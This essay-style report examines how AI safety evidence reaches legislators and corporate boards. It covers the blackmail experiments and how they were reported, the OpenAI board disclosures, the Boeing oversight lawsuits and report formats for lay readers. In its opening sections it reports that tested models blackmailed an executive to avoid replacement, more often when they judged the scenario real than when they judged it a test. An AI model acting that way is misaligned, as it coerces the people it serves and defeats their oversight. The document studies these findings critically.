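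Fortune (2025) reported that all the leading models behaved similarly and that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79%. That was true only of the five models whose rates the article listed. Seven of the 16 models tested had lower rates, four of them 15% or below. Anthropic had encouraged this reading by opening its own account with a chart of five popular models, all at 79% or more, and putting the full chart further down.

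Two days after Fortune's article, the test came up at a House of Representatives hearing on competition with China. Representative Neal Dunn had read about it in a newsletter by one of the witnesses, Jack Clark of Anthropic (US Congress, 2025). Dunn stressed that it was an experiment but was unsure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude. He worried that his own computer might turn on him and use his banking data, and he asked whether he should be worried and, if not, why not.

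Clark told Dunn not to worry, because AI companies do this kind of research, publish it openly and increasingly work on it with the government. He then warned that nobody would learn of the same behaviour in Chinese models. Dunn now had reason to expect warnings from American companies, but he still didn't know whether the behaviour was likely. Clark could have explained in two sentences that the researchers had removed the models' other options, and that the models never resorted to blackmail without a threat or a conflict. After they also discussed models with hidden triggers, Dunn said he was "not sure I feel a lot better".

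Dunn may also have found it harder to separate the test from fiction because the hearing had opened with a clip from *The Matrix*, a film about a war between people and machines. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes a writer who described this opening but still considered the hearing the most serious congressional discussion of advanced AI so far. The blackmail test helped put the subject on the agenda, even though the discussion left out most of what made the test informative.

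Critics objected to both the scenario and the way researchers described it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Ape researchers at the time collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. A presenter who sincerely believes in a demonstration can therefore still mislead an audience.

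Summerfield and colleagues accept that the risk should be taken seriously. They ask for fewer anecdotes, proper control conditions, clearer theories and less language that attributes human motives to models. Anthropic's full study meets the first two requests reasonably well because it includes repeated runs and controls. It does less well on language, since it describes models as having calculated that harm was their best option.

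Another objection is that small choices of wording produced the result. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Wyatt Walls, whose own test suggested that the self-preservation depended on one line of the instructions. Walls found this worrying too, because people will give real systems many badly written instructions. The objection weakens claims about how models behave in general, but it doesn't show that businesses are safe from the problem.

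The researchers conceded much of the criticism in advance. They wrote that they had no evidence of such behaviour in real use, and called a more extreme version, in which a model could let the executive die, "extremely contrived". They also acknowledged that their prompts placed many important clues side by side. The programmer Willison notes that they compared this to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun shown on stage must eventually go off. They argued that contrived tests can reveal a danger before it causes harm. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* also defends the tests, but a reply to it calls for a way to measure how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards drastic action, so that people can compare test prompts with ordinary business ones. Legislators would learn more from such a measure than from another alarming transcript.

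The models may also have been only playing along with an obvious test. To check this, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. In 500 runs, it blackmailed 55% of the time when it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it said it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model misbehaved only because it recognised the test, but Anthropic cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

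Officials sometimes notice what a developer's account leaves out. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real systems during tests, the congressman Greg Casar (2026) exchanged letters with the company. He objected that its reply mentioned follow-up experiments but gave very little information on their results. He also pointed out that because Anthropic had withheld the logs, nobody outside the company could check its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. Officials can reread a letter and compare it with their original questions, which is difficult to do with a video or a witness's answer. Casar may just have been a more persistent questioner, though, so one exchange doesn't prove that letters work better.

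### Measuring the effect on viewers

These cases establish that demonstrations can mislead officials, and the Cruise documents show in unusual detail how one did, but the cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The Cruise case became public because another agency knew about the dragging and the DMV took action. Misleading demonstrations that nobody discovers are never reported. Successful ones probably go unrecorded too, because there is little reason to investigate a meeting that went well. The fourth Cruise meeting comes closest to a documented success among these cases, but it involved a recording of an accident, not a live test of an AI system.

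No published experiment seems to have measured how much demonstrations change legislators' beliefs, or how much live AI demonstrations change the beliefs of any audience. The nearest evidence is about written material. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 American adults with no background in computer science before and after they read several pages about AI.

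Most participants read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, and only some versions described the systems in human terms. This wording made little difference to participants' views, including their confidence in safety testing. The language that Summerfield and colleagues criticise may therefore do less immediate harm than they fear, although repeated exposure could have a larger effect.

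Another 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards they had less confidence in safety testing and a more negative view of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if views changed than if they didn't. The factor was about 37 for safety testing and about 147,000 for the effect on society.

The result for safety testing is less secure than a factor of 37 suggests. Participants answered one set of questions about testing before reading and a different set afterwards, with the two sets always in the same order, so the second set may have drawn more pessimistic answers regardless of what participants had read. The analysis also compared readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, not with those of people who had read something else. The question about society was a single item, so that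 change is easier to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after design with the audience of a book talk at Harvard, who had chosen to attend.

Even a reliable change in confidence would not show whether readers had become better judges. To test for calibrated trust, researchers would need systems with known faults. They could show some legislative staff a complete demonstration of a faulty system and others a version that stops before the fault appears, then ask both groups whether they would approve the system and what else they would want to see. A third group, given only a written summary, would help test whether watching a demonstration makes people less likely to ask questions.

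## Cases in which directors lacked the safety information they needed

Directors have much better access to a company than the officials who watched Cruise's video. They meet regularly, can demand documents and can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board had these powers in 2022 and 2023, as did Boeing's when the company developed the 737 MAX airliner. Both boards still seem to have lacked safety information that others at their companies had.

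### What OpenAI's directors learned late

Helen Toner was a director of OpenAI when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. She testified that the board learned of the launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). A federal jury in Oakland, California, watched her recorded testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the charitable mission he had helped to fund. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things".

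Two other former directors gave similar accounts. Shivon Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Tasha McCauley also brought up the release in her testimony.

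OpenAI's staff may have had an innocent reason for not telling the board. ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5, a model that developers could already use, so they may have thought of it as a new interface rather than a new product. But opening a chat page to the public is different from offering a tool to programmers, and a board needs to know about a launch before it can ask about the risks.

Inaccurate information can do more damage than no information, because directors who think they have an answer stop asking. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before getting the committee's approval. On a podcast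 in 2024, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that directors therefore could not tell how well those processes worked.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman made a false statement to her, not to the board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman said the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about the model GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's expert on non-profits, David Schizer, said a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming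 the lawyer's facts were true, according to Piedmont Exedra.

Even a genuine approval may have meant little. Toner described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

The directors took a long time to act on their doubts. Toner said that Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" (Fortune, 2024). *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying that the board eventually acted on "a pattern of behavior" and not on any single cause. The process began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, confided his concerns to Toner. He then wrote the board a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying".

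A pattern can be good evidence even if every incident has an excuse. Suppose an omission is twice as likely from an executive who resists oversight as from one who is just busy. A director who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the executive resists oversight should raise it to 18% after one omission and to 64% after four. This calculation assumes the incidents are independent, so it would not apply to four complaints from one unhappy colleague.

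The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but couldn't persuade the company that it was right. Despite her complaints, Murati wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. To keep the company from falling apart, Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return. Altman was back within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Directors who depend on confidential warnings may have little they can show to employees and investors when they act.

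### What remains in dispute

Altman denies being dishonest. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports his testimony that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". He also acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" and a big difference of opinion. It is therefore possible that the board was badly informed without anyone intending it.

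The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, which published only a summary of the review, in March 2024. According to the summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety or security. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. These findings are compatible with much of Toner's account, since a director can stop trusting what she hears about safety processes without believing that a particular product is dangerous.

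The trial did not settle whether Altman misled the board or Murati, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It reached that verdict on 18 May 2026 in less than two hours. Its role was advisory, but the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The evidence is strongest on ChatGPT's launch, because three former directors described it. The claim about the GPT-4 enhancements depends mainly on Toner's account, and the claim about legal clearance depends mainly on Murati's. Field (2026) argues in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that Murati's documents "mostly confuse her own story". Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's current safety committee, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit before safety, but he joined the board in August 2024, after all these events.

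### Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor made the aircraft's nose appear too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. According to a 2020 report by a House of Representatives committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

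Somebody at Boeing had run a revealing test, but the board had no reliable way to hear about such results. Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claim proceed. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular safety reporting. It depended on updates that managers gave when they chose to, which Zurn described as mostly favourable or strategic. She wrote that the directors treated the first crash largely as a publicity and litigation problem and did not investigate whether the aircraft was safe.

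Both boards learned from outside the normal reporting line that they had lacked safety information. OpenAI's directors found out from social media and worried colleagues. At Boeing, the problem emerged after two crashes, when shareholders used their right under Delaware law to inspect company records and found how little the board had discussed safety. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advised other directors to keep records of their oversight that they could produce in response to such a request.

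Zurn had to assume at that stage that the shareholders' allegations were true. The parties settled before trial, and no court found that the directors had broken the law. The settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million and a new safety committee.

### The duty to set up and watch a reporting system

Zurn was applying the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 Delaware case. It requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to serious legal and compliance risks, and then to monitor that system. They can be liable if they set up no system, or if they consciously ignore the system or its warnings. They can also be liable for deliberately making the company break the law for profit.

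Shareholders rarely win these cases. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes the judge in the 1996 case, who called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders must show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, and even gross negligence is not enough. Before any trial, shareholders usually also have to show that most of the board faces a substantial risk of liability. Otherwise the board decides whether the company should sue.

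In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court made the duty more demanding in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Listeria in its products had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee or regular process for food safety. The court allowed the claim to proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food. The 2021 Boeing decision extended this reasoning to aircraft safety. After these two cases, a board needed its own system for monitoring the main danger in its business, and could not rely on general discussions of risk or the company's compliance with regulations instead.

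The *TransUnion* decision of October 2024 showed that a board with an oversight system needs to prove little. Shareholders accused directors of the credit agency of failing to ensure that it followed an agreement with the federal consumer regulator. The disputes were about details such as the size of a disclaimer and the position of a tick box. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims, writing that "[i]mperfect compliance is not bad faith." Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Emphasizes the High Burden of Pleading Oversight Claim* (2024) points out that even "inadequate, delayed or misguided" steps toward compliance weaken a claim against directors.

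### The door plug and the well-informed board

Boeing later became a rare test case for whether better reporting prevents accidents. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely. Shareholders sued again, and the case went to the same judge.

The safety committee of Boeing's board received many reports, but Zurn (2026) found in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that much of this reporting "had nothing to do with the causes of the door plug blowout". The reports covered safety incidents, defects, repair work and employees' concerns. According to Zurn, the committee's members had relevant expertise and met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting.

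Workers had removed four bolts to open the door plug and repair some rivets, and nobody put the bolts back. None of the workers on the job that day had experience with door plugs. They made no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the work before the aircraft left the factory.

The board's reports came closest to the problem when dealing with record-keeping. Managers had told the directors about missing or incorrect manufacturing records and had promised training and "improved data analytics and dashboard visibility". But a dashboard built from records can show only recorded jobs, so a removal with no paperwork would not appear on it.

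Other figures were hard to interpret. In December 2023, a month before the accident, the safety committee learned from a report that employees had filed fewer reports through Boeing's Speak Up programme than in 2022. That could mean they had fewer concerns or that, like the hospital staff who kept their suspicions to themselves, they were less willing to raise them.

In a much better designed check, Boeing staff deliberately left objects on aircraft to see whether inspectors found them. Kaur recommends testing AI evaluators in a similar way, with models known to be dangerous. Boeing's check could measure how often inspectors missed stray debris, but not how often they failed to notice a missing bolt. A director who saw a good result for debris might easily have felt reassured about inspection in general.

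In August 2026 Zurn dismissed the claims. The reports had not alerted the board to continuing violations of law or to a risk of serious harm to the company that the board had a duty to act on, and nothing suggested bad faith.

### Whether the law rewards dashboards

The two Boeing decisions give some support to the suspicion that Delaware law rewards a board more for having a dashboard than for understanding it. In one case, the board had no safety committee or regular reports, and the claim against the directors ended in one of the largest settlements of its kind. In the other, the board had both, and the directors won even though an aircraft had flown without the bolts meant to hold part of it in place.

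A documented good-faith system "remains a bulwark against Caremark liability", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026), and *Duty of Oversight* adds that good records may discourage shareholders' lawyers from suing. It is much easier for a lawyer to check whether the minutes mention safety than whether anyone at the meeting understood the discussion.

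The requirement of bad faith may protect directors who understand little, because a director cannot consciously ignore a warning they don't recognise. A colleague who understands the warning and does nothing faces a greater risk of liability. Zurn also required a warning to be "sufficiently similar" to the harm that followed. A board might receive no such warning before the first AI accident of a particular kind.

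Before the ruling, some shareholders' lawyers argued that a company that reforms after misconduct and then fails again should face stiffer liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026). That would give boards a reason to find out whether their reforms worked. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* describes the decision as narrower than other recent ones, so a different judge might be more receptive to the lawyers' argument.

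But there is a good argument for the court's approach. The shareholders treated almost every update on manufacturing problems as a warning that the board had ignored. If courts accepted that, directors would face less legal risk if they received fewer reports, and managers would have a reason to leave problems out of the reports they did send. Zurn regarded frequent, detailed reporting as "a best practice" and objected that the shareholders were treating it as "evidence of disloyalty".

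Judges are also poorly placed to test what directors understood, because after an accident the one relevant line in hundreds of pages looks obvious. Boeing's directors did more than collect reports. The safety committee met within a day of the accident and twice more within a week, and an inspection of the factory followed on 18 January. Directors who set up an oversight system and knowingly ignore it can still be liable.

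On balance, the law protects directors more for having a reporting system than for understanding what it reports, because courts consider whether directors tried to stay informed and seldom whether they succeeded. That test is reasonable for deciding who should pay damages, but a dismissed lawsuit is poor evidence that a board knew what was happening. Most of the pressure to understand has to come from outside the courts. After the door plug accident, for example, the aviation regulator capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month.

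Directors of AI developers may face even less legal pressure than Boeing's. Delaware courts give directors much more freedom in managing business risk than in legal compliance. Hogan Lovells describes a case against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to attack its customers. The court dismissed the case for lack of bad faith, and the judge noted that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk.

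A criminal who uses an AI model to write malware poses a similar problem. State laws such as California's SB 53 turn some safety measures into legal duties, so directors who knowingly let a company break these laws would be in a weaker position. The December 2026 accord is voluntary, so a court might treat a failure to follow it as a business matter. *MoFo's Red Flags Everywhere!* advises boards to ask for regular AI reports and to use audits or independent assessments to check that controls exist in practice. Such checks go further than the Delaware cases seem to require.

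### Questions that might have exposed the gaps

Directors did not need technical training to ask most of the questions that could have helped.

| What the directors missed | What they could have asked | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|
| The launch of ChatGPT | What will the company release before our next meeting? | Probably, if managers had already planned the launch |
| Two GPT-4 enhancements without approval | Can we see the safety committee's written decisions? | Probably, if the committee kept records |
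| The disputed legal clearance | Can the head of the legal department confirm this? | Yes, but only if the directors had heard of the claim |
| The danger of the 737 MAX software | What happens if one sensor fails, and how did pilots cope in tests? | Possibly, if the question reached the engineers |
| The missing door plug bolts | How would we find out about work that nobody recorded? | It might have exposed the weakness, but probably not the faulty aircraft |

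Checking a sample of management's claims takes little time. If Toner's account is right, a director who picked one of the three GPT-4 enhancements at random and asked for proof of its approval would have had a two-in-three chance of finding that it had not been approved. If directors did this at every meeting, managers would be less likely to take it as an accusation. A safety committee with the power to halt a release could require the original approval record before consenting.

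Such checks work only on claims that somebody has made, so they would have helped Boeing's board much less in 2018, when it had few regular safety claims to check, or in 2023, when the decisive fact was missing from the records.

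## Tests of report formats on lay readers

Directors ask for original records only when something makes them doubt a summary. A well-designed report could raise that doubt where it is warranted by making clear what nobody has tested. Researchers have proposed several report formats for readers without technical training, but they have tested only some of these, mostly on how well people use the information on the page.

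### A card instead of a full report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment. The card begins with an AI system's name, purpose and risk category under the EU's AI Act. It then lists the system's benefits, its risks with a remedy for each, the data it collects and the accuracy of its models. The card ends with ways to report a problem, the company's registered office and any certifications, and a code links to the full report.

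The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race. Each person read a card about one supermarket system and a full report about another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After reading each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Two of the researchers marked the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

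| Group | Average mark with the report | Average mark with the card | Time with the report | Time with the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |

Members of the public who used the card wrote better emails than compliance experts who used the full report, although the groups had slightly different tasks. The card also raised the average number of arguments in the public's emails from 1.57 to 2.34, and 70% of these participants preferred it.

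But the study did not measure whether readers notice gaps. Emails earned marks for naming risks and remedies, and a score of 4 required more than two of each. Since the card lists risks and remedies side by side, a writer could earn a good mark by copying from it. Only the description of a 5 mentioned risks missing from the document, and an email could earn a 5 without naming any. The researchers never removed important information from a card to test whether readers would notice.

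A short card might even make gaps harder to notice, as the short list of a car's attributes did for students. One participant, a developer, did feel that "there may be something missing in the big picture". This fits the earlier finding that experts notice more omissions, but it is only one comment.

Bogucka and colleagues also cite an experiment in which non-experts found a short description of an AI model easier to understand than a long one, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short one. Brevity alone may therefore make readers slightly suspicious, but it is unclear whether that suspicion leads them to ask the right questions.

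### Telling readers what is missing

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) tells readers directly about some gaps. Its website collects about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks. The default view, designed for regulators and other policy readers with little time, explains in plain language what each benchmark measures, what its main caveat is and how it is meant to be used.

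If nobody has published a test's settings, the site displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also shows whether the developer or an outside party reported a score, and warns readers when their scores differ. Technical readers can switch to a view that names each missing setting. The site gives no grades, because Reuel and colleagues want to make omissions visible without ranking developers.

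Of the results analysed, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported the same model's performance on the same benchmark, the outside evaluators had published, on average, 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none.

Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from more than one party. Where Reuel and colleagues could compare scores from several organisations, 52% of comparisons showed a gap above their 5% threshold. For example, published scores for GPT-5 on one mathematics test ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. A director who saw only the higher score would have no reason to doubt it. Some of these gaps may not be real, because the software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right only 77% of the time in a check.

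Another easily misread headline figure is that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues look for. Their database had a detailed description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. The median benchmark has no description, so the 10.7% probably reflects gaps in the database more than gaps in what benchmark designers have published. A legislator who saw only the headline figure could easily blame the designers.

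Explicit warnings will probably help, since people in the camera experiments moderated their ratings once something alerted them to missing facts. But readers may soon stop noticing a warning that applies to 96.5% of results, just as hospital boards get used to red marks. The warnings also cover only tests that somebody ran and published, so a hazard that nobody has tested has no score and therefore no warning.

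Reuel and colleagues have not yet tested whether the warnings change anyone's judgment. They showed the site to a small group of practitioners recruited through their own networks (the paper gives the number as both 10 and 12). Feedback was generally positive, and the head of policy at a non-profit called the time saved "huge". Most of the interviewees did technical work on AI, so their approval is weak evidence of how lay readers would respond. The team is still planning systematic usability tests.

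### Summaries of a safety case

Some developers and regulators hope to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case usually supports a blunt claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) discusses three formats for telling executives and regulators how far to trust such a claim.

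In a "sentencing statement", an idea from Bloomfield and Rushby, an assessor records their personal judgment. They declare that they understand the system, can follow the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, have actively explored doubts, and have identified what evidence could disprove the claim. A lay director can turn each point into a question, such as "Which doubts did you explore?" Without such questions, the statement could become a formality, much like the experts' code-of-conduct declarations in the Australian murder case.

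The second format is a visual summary that shows ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of agreement among experts, along with a numerical level of confidence. In the example by Barrett and colleagues, the three ratings could all be good while the number is low. This can happen because small doubts about each part of an argument compound. If an argument needs all seven of its independent parts to hold, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). With 100 parts at that level, confidence in the whole would fall to about 50%.

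In another example, Barrett and colleagues gave the parts of a small argument hypothetical confidence levels between 60% and 90%, which produced an overall confidence of 17%. This means that the argument probably fails to establish that the system is safe, which could be true even of a safe system. A director might instead take it to mean that the system has an 83% chance of being dangerous. Barrett and colleagues accept that these figures are more useful for comparing arguments than as absolute measures of confidence. Their recommendation to show one to executives is therefore odd, because executives are the readers most likely to take it literally.

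The third format is a "safety-case on a page", which should stay true to the original argument while emphasising what matters most to the reader, but somebody has to decide which doubts to leave out. Barrett and colleagues report no test of any of these formats. They recommend randomised trials, and advise that a format's designers take no part in collecting feedback on it. The Impact Assessment Card study did not meet that standard, because members of the team behind the card marked the emails.

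*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) proposes a grid that an expert fills in for a particular system and task. The expert rates five areas from 1 to 4: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. The performance rating shows how well people understand the system's performance, so a system that performs poorly can rate highly if testers have measured it thoroughly.

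For example, ChatGPT running GPT-4 did well on a general science test but earned only level 2 for answering an analyst's questions about nuclear science, because the tests were not specific to that subject. A low level could alert a lay reader that a system has been tested only in another setting. The reader still has to trust the expert who chose the level. Steinmetz and colleagues give two worked examples but report no test on users.

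### Drug facts boxes

Medicine has a format with better evidence behind it, the drug facts box. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed this one-page table, which shows a drug's benefits and harms side by side, with numbers, for a single use. According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review that Woloshin co-wrote, consumers in randomised trials understood more and made better-informed choices with the box than with standard drug information. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* also compared drug facts boxes with standard leaflets, in a randomised survey. The researchers had looked for earlier work on whether leaflet readers can tell which symptoms a drug actually causes, and found none.

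The box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows why the format works. It states that the drug's two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or daily functioning, and it gives figures for serious harms, including brain swelling or bleeding. A patient can see that the harms outweigh the benefits without understanding how the drug works.

An AI developer could adapt the comparison with a placebo. A report on biological weapons risk, for instance, could show how many novices completed a difficult laboratory task with the model's help and how many completed it without. But for catastrophes that have never happened, the developer would have to enter an expert's estimate in the box or leave the cell empty. Even readers who better understand what a box contains might not notice what the trials left out.

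### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Developers may fear that if they admit what they don't know, overseers will stop trusting everything else they report. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether people trust facts and numbers less when told how uncertain they are. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

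In the first experiment, people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Those who read about unemployment learned that an estimated 1,484,000 people were out of work. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table combines the three topics.

| Average rating | Single figure | Figure with a range | Figure with a verbal caveat |
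|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, giving a numerical range slightly reduced readers' trust in the number and had almost no effect on their trust in its source. Verbal caveats reduced both more, though the effect on trust in the source was still small. On the BBC site, trust did not change significantly when readers saw unemployment reported as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)".

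*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result among 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. However, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups on breast cancer screening in which a confidence interval confused less-educated women and lowered their trust, while better-educated women were more accepting.

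These results are more encouraging for a developer that wants to keep an overseer's trust than for an overseer who wants that trust to be calibrated. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. In a separate British study with 2,309 people, Kerr and colleagues gave some participants only a forecast of about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day and gave others the range as well, from 371 to 1,081. Those who saw the range considered the forecast no more uncertain than those who did not. Ranges may reduce trust so little partly because many readers hardly take them in. A safety committee could similarly read that a failure rate is "0.1% (range 0% to 1%)" and remember only the 0.1%.

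Developers usually can't give a numerical range for a hazard they haven't tested. They can only say something like "We have not tested whether the model can do this", which resembles the verbal caveats that reduced trust. Some loss of trust is appropriate when the gap is real, but it gives developers a reason not to disclose the gap, especially since receivers in the experiments by Jin and colleagues were not suspicious enough when information was withheld. Neither van der Bles nor Kerr tested statements about missing tests, so it is unknown how much these statements reduce trust. A rule requiring every developer to list its gaps would at least stop candid developers from looking worse than the rest.

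### A study of real overseers

None of these studies asked directors, regulators or legislators to judge the results of AI safety tests. The closest are the interviews about Evaluation Cards, which included a few policy staff, and the experiments on control charts with hospital decision-makers. Anyone who recommends a format for AI safety committees is therefore extrapolating from other readers or other subjects.

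A direct study would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could ask directors, regulators and legislative staff to review reports on two fictional AI models. One model would have a complete set of tests, while the other would have a serious gap, such as being tested only in a chat window when customers will connect it to their files. Each participant would receive both reports in the same randomly chosen format, perhaps a conventional summary or a card listing untested hazards. For each model, they would approve the release, reject it or ask for more information, and write down what they wanted to know. The researchers would count how many participants asked about the gap before anyone mentioned it.

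The complete report is essential, as these invented results show.

| Format | Approve the model with complete tests | Approve the model with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% |
| B | 40% | 35% |
| C | 85% | 40% |

Only format C helps readers tell the two models apart. Format B makes them suspicious of everything, so it would have looked best if the researchers had used only the report with the gap.

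The main obstacle is finding enough overseers. If 20% of readers notice the gap with the conventional summary and 40% notice it with the new format, a study needs about 80 people per format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the new format raises the share only to 30%, the study needs about 290 per format. Roughly 600 directors answer PwC's annual survey, so a comparison of two formats on that scale is feasible. Researchers could test early versions on members of the public and recruit directors only for the final comparison.

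## A report page that shows a safety committee what has not been tested

Committees will have to choose a format before anyone runs such a study, because the companies in the accord aim to hold their board committee meetings by 31 January 2027. The page proposed here, which nobody has tried on a safety committee, draws on experiments with other readers, practices from other professions and some arithmetic.

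### One release, two pages

Suppose a developer wants to release version 4.2 of a model. Customers will use it in a chat window, as an agent that can browse the web, or as an agent that can also read and change their files. The safety committee receives this summary.

| Safety area | Tests passed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with cyberattacks | 99.8% | Green |
| Helping with biological weapons | 100% | Green |
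| Helping with chemical weapons | 100% | Green |
| Entering systems without permission | 98.3% | Green |

Below the table are three short lines: "99.6% of 1,660 tests passed", "Externally tested" and "Recommendation: release".

All of these figures are correct. The next table presents the same facts by hazard and setting. A combination counts as tested only if testers ran at least 300 trials on version 4.2 and reported the result.

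| Hazard | Chat window | Agent with web access | Agent with web access and customer files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a user attack a network | 0 failures in 600 trials. Company, 16 February, version 4.2 | EARLIER VERSION ONLY. 2 failures in 400 trials. Outside evaluator, 9 January, version 4.1 | NOT TESTED |
| Helps a user make a biological weapon | 0 failures in 300 trials. Outside evaluator, 17 February, version 4.2 | NOT TESTED | NOT TESTED |
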